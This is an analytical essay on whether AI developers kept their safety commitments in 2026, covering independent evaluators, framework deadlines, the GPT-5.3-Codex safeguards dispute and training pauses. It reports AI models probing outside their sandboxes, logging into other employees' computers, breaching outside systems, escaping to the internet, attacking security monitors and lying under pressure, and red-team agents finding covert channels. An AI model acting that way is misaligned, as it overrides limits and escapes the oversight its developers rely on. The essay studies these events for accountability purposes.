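Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

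| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic | Risks across the company | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR, OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
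| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
| Transluce, OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with access only to approved material and researchers |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | The internal workings of models, including during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

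Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the evaluators were good choices, but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The table supports both assessments. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. An employee isn't normally limited to colleagues whom the company has picked.

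Apollo Research may not publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule matters most when managers have dismissed an employee's warning, because the employee's account can pass back through the company before it reaches the public, which an outside channel should prevent. The rule is sensible in guarding against an employee who may be mistaken, but requiring supporting evidence would do that without giving OpenAI a part in the decision.

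Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. In an earlier METR project, separate from the embedded programme, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. METR disclosed this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat quoted him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

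His argument is reasonable, but it means that readers have to trust METR instead of examining the evidence. They have some reason to, because METR did not simply repeat the company's view when it reviewed Anthropic's work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers supply access and computing credits.

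Other evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares, but it pays for the work of Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large and may not depend on Anthropic's money, but the partners who manage the relationship may still want to keep the client. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though he thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

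### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a friendly auditor and gave it little access would face no penalty under the accord.

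OpenAI presented its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September 12 pledge. The difference between the pledge and the accord matters because a company could satisfy the accord with an independent assessment of its safety controls, while employee-like access would let an evaluator look for problems nobody had asked it to assess.

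A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company misrepresents what it is doing. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court accepts that argument, a developer that claims to have given evaluators full access will need to be able to prove it.

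## The record on deadlines, evaluations and published reports

AI developers have rarely had to pause, so most of the evidence on whether they keep their own rules comes from routine duties, such as publishing a framework on time, testing a model before release and issuing a promised report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024.

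The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five each earned at most two of the three available points. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores, which add up to at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

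A company scored zero if it published no evidence of its security measures, even if it had some. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a careful company has good reasons not to describe its defences. The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Without that commitment, the average would be about 47%.

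The study measures what the companies disclosed, so it cannot establish how they behaved. But it does show that the White House worded the commitments loosely. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about one in four, partly because they could not tell what a commitment required.

### Frameworks due by February 2025

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled before xAI had finished its framework, shows that 11 of the 20 signatories had published one. Seven had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

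By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, with NVIDIA the twelfth, and the other eight were about ten months late. One of the eight was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Z.ai in late 2025, although the company had a written policy of telling a regulator if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.

xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken promises. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late.

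Under the new version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they believe to be false when under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks than in one that only talks.

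xAI's framework also noted that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That would have allowed xAI to argue that this model was worth releasing despite its score. It argued instead that the rule did not cover the model. Unless the framework exempted coding models, which Gallagher does not report, xAI broke its promise.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which is within the limit. But on a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so a model that really lied 50.5% of the time could easily have passed.

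### Late tests and late reports

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed several lapses. It had finished one quarterly round of tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, it might have missed basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that these lapses had created no more than minimal risk.

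Anthropic's three-day delay was probably the least important of its lapses. An ability that doubles every four months grows by less than 2% in three days. Poor elicitation can hide far more than that, as when the testers in the earlier example drew out only two thirds of a model's ability. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that better testing would have given the same answer, though the company volunteered lapses that nobody outside was likely to have found.

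Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its White House commitments, it had promised to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model it released. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a short report of this kind, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental, but the public was using the model during those weeks, and calling it experimental did nothing to reduce the risk.

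Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini 3 model reasons for longer, is a harder case to judge. Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

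According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

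She may be right, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence. A jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is also a material increase whichever model produced it, so the point matters less than it seems. If Google ran the further tests before launch, it kept its promise to evaluate, and its first answer was wrong. Google published no results with the update, so outsiders can't tell whether it did, and the case remains disputed. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a "substantially modified" model, so whether the update counted as one also has legal consequences.

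### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to protect the company from its own model, for instance if the model tried to sabotage research or escape monitoring.

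OpenAI published its account of the model's safety, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on the same day. The company wrote that it had been monitoring internal use for five months but checked activity only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. It added that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

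The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and so violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

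The framework mentions autonomy where it describes the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside that description does not make autonomy a condition. A second table gives OpenAI some support. It requires a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, which would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating alone were enough. But this rule would still add a requirement for biology, so the two rules are compatible.

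Before the dispute began, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the wording was clear, and the critics' reading is the better one.

OpenAI's defence is weak even if its reading is correct, because it used two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. It also admitted that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. American government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over "tens of hours" of analysis, which makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out but doesn't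 prove it.

OpenAI also had time to correct the wording before the launch. In November 2025, it wrote in the system card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected models to reach High for cybersecurity "in the near future". A clarification that month would have seemed routine, but OpenAI issued it with the launch, which made it look like an excuse. The company may still have sincerely overlooked the flaw until it had to apply the rule.

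The argument resumed in July after the Hugging Face breach. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models responsible had worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about its framework, but said it was conducting a thorough review.

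The breach involved later models, so it is poor evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But it does mean that OpenAI could no longer rely on the absence of long-range autonomy. Before July, the company had not been monitoring the evaluation in which the breach began. OpenAI might reply that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", but then the argument would also depend on what that phrase means.

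No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the February allegation. That month, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself, because SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over a developer's failure to comply, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

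California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach rests on older laws, not SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. A court may therefore examine whether OpenAI kept that promise, though not whether it kept the one in dispute since February. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state served a subpoena in September and that, according to the state, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

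### Duties that developers kept

Watchdogs collect broken promises, so it is hard to tell from their lists how often developers break them. Five broken promises would be half of ten but only 2.5% of 200, and nobody has published a full count of the promises developers have made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

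OpenAI kept at least one promise that was likely to embarrass it. In July 2026, it said it would publish a technical report on the Hugging Face breach once its review was complete, and it did so on August 26. OpenAI had left itself free to choose the date and contents, but it still described its own mistakes in the report.

OpenAI also put a lot of work into another duty that came with GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating, guarding against misuse by customers. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the safeguards, nearly two years of work for one person. They found six ways past it that worked on every test request. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a method that often worked. OpenAI published these results and released the model anyway, reasoning that attackers would still have to get past its other safeguards.

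OpenAI judged for itself whether the protection was good enough, but it made a real effort and published unflattering results. The company wrote that it had concentrated on misuse because it considered this the most immediate risk. It had done much less about the danger from the model itself, which the same part of its framework covers.

### What the kept promises had in common

Four features might make a promise easier to enforce: a fixed date, a named document, a way for outsiders to check it, and a legal penalty.

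| Promise | Fixed date | Named document | Outsiders could check | Legal penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three-monthly tests | Yes | No | No | No | Three days late |
| xAI's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Six months late |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | At release | Yes | Yes | No | Three weeks late |
| OpenAI's report on the breach | No | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
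| xAI's limit on lying | At release | No | Yes | No | Broken |
| Google's new tests for Deep Think | No | No | No | Possibly | Disputed |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | No | Yes, but internal | Partly | Yes, if the critics are right | Disputed |

These are only seven cases, and most were included because a critic found fault. Still, each developer that owed the public a document eventually produced it. The promises that were broken or disputed could have delayed a product or restricted its use inside the company. A report takes staff time, but a developer can publish it late, when the product is already earning money, whereas it has to meet a limit on what it may release before the release happens.

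A deadline makes it obvious when a developer is late, but it doesn't ensure that the published document is good, as xAI's placeholders showed. Outside readers can work quickly. The press reported the Midas Project's allegation, which relied largely on OpenAI's own admissions, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was still too late to stop the release, and such allegations could lead developers to admit less.

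Penalties are the hardest feature to judge. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and both cases in which it might apply are unresolved. The law may also have changed what developers write. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. If she is right, Anthropic faces no legal penalty for breaking the detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the framework that is legally enforceable contains little that Anthropic could violate.

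Some promises also depend on what the developer finds when it tests its own model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A developer could run every test on time, publish every report and still give in to that pressure. None of the four features would reveal this unless the outsiders could see the evidence behind the finding.

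Gallagher would no longer let the companies write the standards. She points to American accounting, in which an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. His objection applies less to a body that would only interpret the rules developers have already written. In November 2025, when OpenAI expected to reach the High level soon, it could have asked such a body whether the safeguards depended on autonomy and received an answer before the launch.

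## The pauses of 2026 and whether the written rules caused them

A developer loses very little by publishing a report late, but stopping a training run leaves chips and staff idle and gives rivals time to catch up. The pauses of 2026 are therefore a harder test of whether developers keep their rules. The table lists the main pauses, and its last column counts only rules that the developer had published before it paused.

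| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | What allowed a restart | Length | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | It looked for ways out of its sandbox | Employees' use of the model | New tests, stronger safeguards and monitoring | Unknown | Possibly, on a disputed reading |
| OpenAI, tool-using research | The Hugging Face breach | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-connected tools | A separate check of each workload | From July 20, varied by workload | No known rule |
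| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | The breach | Training of the latest models meant for release | Hardened systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks | Only a general promise to slow or stop |
| OpenAI, Astra | Tests that could not rule out Critical ability | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Meeting those requirements | From August 7, varied by workload | Yes, and perhaps a wider stop |
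| OpenAI, largest planned run | The breach and the Astra finding | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements in place | Until August 28 | Yes, on a broad reading |
| OpenAI, September | A model's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of frontier models | Repairs after AI agents had attacked the defences | 11 days | Only for the run in which it happened |
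| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Anthropic, tests and training environments | Models reached real systems during tests | Some cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Unknown | Several weeks for the training environments | No known rule |
| Anthropic, pre-training | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of training for its next base model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | At least six weeks | No |
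| Anthropic, advanced models | They had not met its standards, or tests were unfinished | General release of some, wider internal use of one | Meeting the standards or finishing the tests | Unknown | Unclear |
| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | Release | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |

OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision in its announcements of August 7, August 18 or September 1. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, Amodei announced the training delay himself.

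### A model that kept trying

OpenAI disclosed in July that it had withdrawn a new model from its own employees. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one "often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox", OpenAI wrote. When a resource was missing, it tried to log in to other computers in the research cluster, including some that belonged to other employees, according to IT Brief UK. On another occasion it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it could run.

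OpenAI withdrew the model because of behaviour it had seen in use, before any outside company was known to have suffered harm. A written rule may also have applied. Critics read the clause in dispute since February as requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. On that reading, OpenAI had to withdraw this model if it was rated High and the company had been using it widely.

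OpenAI first told the public about the pause several weeks after limited use had resumed. The company started with deliberately cautious controls, then adjusted them to interrupt less work, and reported no serious evasion since the restart.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause announced in August as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. This may be right for training, but the earlier withdrawal contradicts it if internal use counts as development.

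### What stopped after the breach

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down the service that supplied containers, the isolated spaces in which models run code during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives this date. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI reported in August that it restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then went through the workloads one by one.

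OpenAI did not say in its August and September announcements when the two-week pause in reinforcement learning began, but it was over by August 18. If it lasted a full 14 days, it began no later than August 4, two days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. That conclusion therefore probably did not cause the pause, although early test results may already have been worrying people.

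One objection is that OpenAI should have paused reinforcement learning straight after the breach. Training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, so continuing it might have made the next model worse. OpenAI partly answers this by saying that it did not know until July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and that on the same day it shut down a service that much of the training needed.

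The training pause could have begun as early as July 20 or as late as August 4, and a 15-day delay would be hard to defend. OpenAI had also missed one version of the model family, which stayed in light use until July 29. Publishing the pause's start date would settle most of the argument. The case for stopping the evaluation in late June is even stronger, because that could have prevented the breach.

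OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent, according to Fortune. In a later post, OpenAI tied the pause directly to the breach. It wrote that it had promised to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, and that it had now "put this commitment into action". Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the safeguards and the second the pause. However, the promise sets no threshold for "unacceptable" risk and doesn't say who judges it, so almost any decision to pause or carry on would be consistent with it.

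### Astra and the words "halt further development"

Astra is the main test of whether a capability threshold can stop work, because nothing had gone wrong with the model and it had taken no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acted because of what Astra could do, and its written rules from 2025 said how it would handle a model with those capabilities.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified which safeguards and security standards that level needs. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. By August 18, some training and evaluation of Astra met those requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, designated Astra as Critical on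 September 1 and began releasing it on September 3.

News reports differed on what the rule required. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Axios's version is weaker than the written rule because it describes a slowdown rather than a "halt", but stricter because the slowdown lasts until the safeguards are in place. Under the written rule, the halt can end once OpenAI has specified a standard, before anyone has built the safeguards.

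On the reading that favours OpenAI, the clause allowed the halt to end once the company had security requirements. It must have had them by August 7, because it was already sorting Astra's workloads by whether they met them. Blocking every workload that fell short therefore went further than the clause demanded, though the framework separately requires adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI had also so far found only that Astra might be Critical.

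The stricter reading is based on how unfinished those requirements were. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it was still "implementing" the new controls. Eleven days later it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for research, and it later set "higher bars" for the environments of its largest runs. A Critical standard also has to cover more than the security of research computers. The safeguards OpenAI described in September included protection against attackers who might use Astra. If no complete standard existed on August 7, all further development of Astra should have stopped that day. OpenAI instead said it had taken steps "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely".

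OpenAI's conduct fits the clause's purpose better than its wording. It held back the training run most likely to produce a more dangerous model until it had set requirements, and it let smaller work continue under tighter control. Whether it complied with the wording depends on whether the August 7 requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judges. The published evidence leaves real doubt about whether it complied during the first three weeks, and much less doubt about the period after August 28.

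The order of events shows a weakness in the rule. The largest run, for future versions of Astra, had been going for four days when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had treated models as High for biological weapons when it could not rule that level out. If it applied the same standard to Astra and the Critical level, the halt applied from August 7. If the halt applied only after a formal designation, it came too late to stop anything, and a developer could always avoid a halt by preparing its safeguards before announcing its finding. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the designation for this reason, and it spent those 25 days gathering more evidence about the model.

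The framework still had effects that can be separated from those of the breach. OpenAI was already hardening its systems by August 7. After the Astra finding, it extended monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools, and it required the strictest security for Astra's workloads. Those measures are the clearest case in 2026 of a capability threshold changing what a developer did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. Staff were therefore applying a rule that they knew would soon change.

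Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would repeat what the July agents had done. OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the breach, and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

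Those are large improvements on the behaviour that mattered in July. They are weaker evidence about other behaviour, since OpenAI had trained Astra with the breach in mind and based the test on it. OpenAI also decided for itself that the results were good enough.

### Eleven days in September

The September pause began after a model in training got past its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a wire report, dates the incident to September 2, but it may have dropped the zero from "20". The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. The Press Trust of India, reporting on OpenAI's September account, gave the same date for the incident.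 If the incident had happened on September 2, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing.

By then, OpenAI had adopted its 30-minute rule, which covered the run that had raised the alert. OpenAI was slow to take the step the rule called for, but it then also stopped other training, evaluation and internal use of its frontier models, which no published rule required.

The test for the restart was more demanding than in July, when OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed within days. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Agents used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

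One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it created a security risk, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times.

These discoveries are good evidence that the systems needed repair and that the pause was worthwhile. They are weaker evidence of how safe the systems were on October 1. OpenAI reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. There could still have been a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. OpenAI announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could question the decision beforehand.

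### Releases held back

On September 28, with training still paused, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. If this account is right, the company stopped after staff spoke up. Only four weeks before, the earlier version of Astra had done very well in OpenAI's tests of whether it obeyed restrictions, which suggests that good results for one version may not carry over to the next.

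The framework requires OpenAI to be satisfied with its safeguards before it releases a High or Critical model, so that rule could have caused this decision. But a company without such a rule would also have reason not to sell a product that ignores its customers' instructions.

Anthropic has held back releases too. In October, Amodei wrote on X that it had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that in November the company postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued.

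Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Meta had disclosed in August that Muse broke into another company's system during a test, but it is unclear whether this caused the delay. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies could manage on their own. Meta's framework contains conditions for halting a release, but a company can delay a launch even if such conditions have not been met.

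### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essay

According to Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, models had reached real computer systems during tests. In response, the company suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks and tools in which a model practises). In a post of August 31, Anthropic had put the training pause at several weeks. Anthropic also reported in the prospectus that it had separately delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new base model while it strengthened protection against theft.

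NDTV mentioned the escapes and the training delay together in its opening sentence, under a headline saying that Anthropic had halted training over security concerns. A reader could easily conclude that the escapes had caused the delay. According to Mathur, Amodei said on November 30 that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred. The two documents are consistent if the escapes led to the suspended tests and paused environments, and the fear of theft led to the later start.

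The prospectus and the essay almost certainly describe the same delay. The prospectus mentioned a recent decision to put off pre-training "for more than a month", and the essay gave the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Training was not due to begin until November, so Anthropic's decision in October postponed it rather than interrupting it. The stated purpose changed between the two documents. The prospectus gave it as protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft, and the essay added better alignment and "a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

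Even if no incident prompted the November delay, earlier incidents could have changed what Amodei considered safe enough. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that his other reason was the Hugging Face breach. It also reports his acknowledgment that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, in part because the company had not filtered out all its faulty training environments.

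No published rule required the delay. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in September was to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors, and neither is likely to have applied. The company's finding that it had crossed its AI research threshold did not trigger the delay either. Anthropic declared that finding on November 10, 15 days after the prospectus had disclosed the decision to delay.

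WPXI reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has not published a test for deciding this. Similarly, Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saw no explanation of how the company would find this out and then act on it.

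### What the pauses cost and who checked them

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The loss can be roughly estimated from the length of the delay. If a capability doubles every four months, a developer that stops for 11 days falls about 6% behind a rival that does not, rising to about 8% after two weeks and 21% after six. The true loss should be much smaller, because none of these pauses stopped all research. OpenAI continued smaller runs in August and kept working on its products, and Anthropic's smaller projects also continued.

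The essay described six weeks as a substantial delay for Anthropic, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. The company had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), or roughly $630 million a week. If the next model would raise that by 10%, a six-week delay to its launch would lose the company about $380 million in sales, and more if customers moved to a rival for good.

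Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier. It reported fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Diverting that many people is a real sacrifice and is harder to fake than a date. Investors seemed untroubled, as the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, though Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes.

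Tech Trenches also argued that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, since no outsider had seen the original start date or would see the real one. The writer still believed the schedule had changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The claim that no outsider can check is probably too strong, since METR's six employees at Anthropic may be able to see when training starts. But an outsider who confirmed both dates would still have to decide whether Anthropic could have been ready in November, because a training run delayed for ordinary engineering reasons looks the same from outside as one held back for safety.

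OpenAI brought in more outside help, mostly to examine the breach. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to confirm what its models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood later found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and had not verified the repairs. None of this work established which training runs had stopped or for how long, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates and scope of all its pauses.

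### Why the developers paused

Rule-following explains the Astra restrictions best. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, tested the model against it, announced an inconvenient result the next day and tied specific restrictions to that result. Rule-following also explains the decision to stop the one run that escaped in September, and it may explain some of the postponed releases. It explains little about OpenAI's two-week pause, which probably began before the Astra finding, or Anthropic's training delay, which was not based on a rule.

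Most of the remaining pauses followed an incident. OpenAI stopped tool-using research and then reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic suspended tests and training environments after its models reached other organisations' systems. Publicity surely added pressure. By August 10, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the congressman's website.

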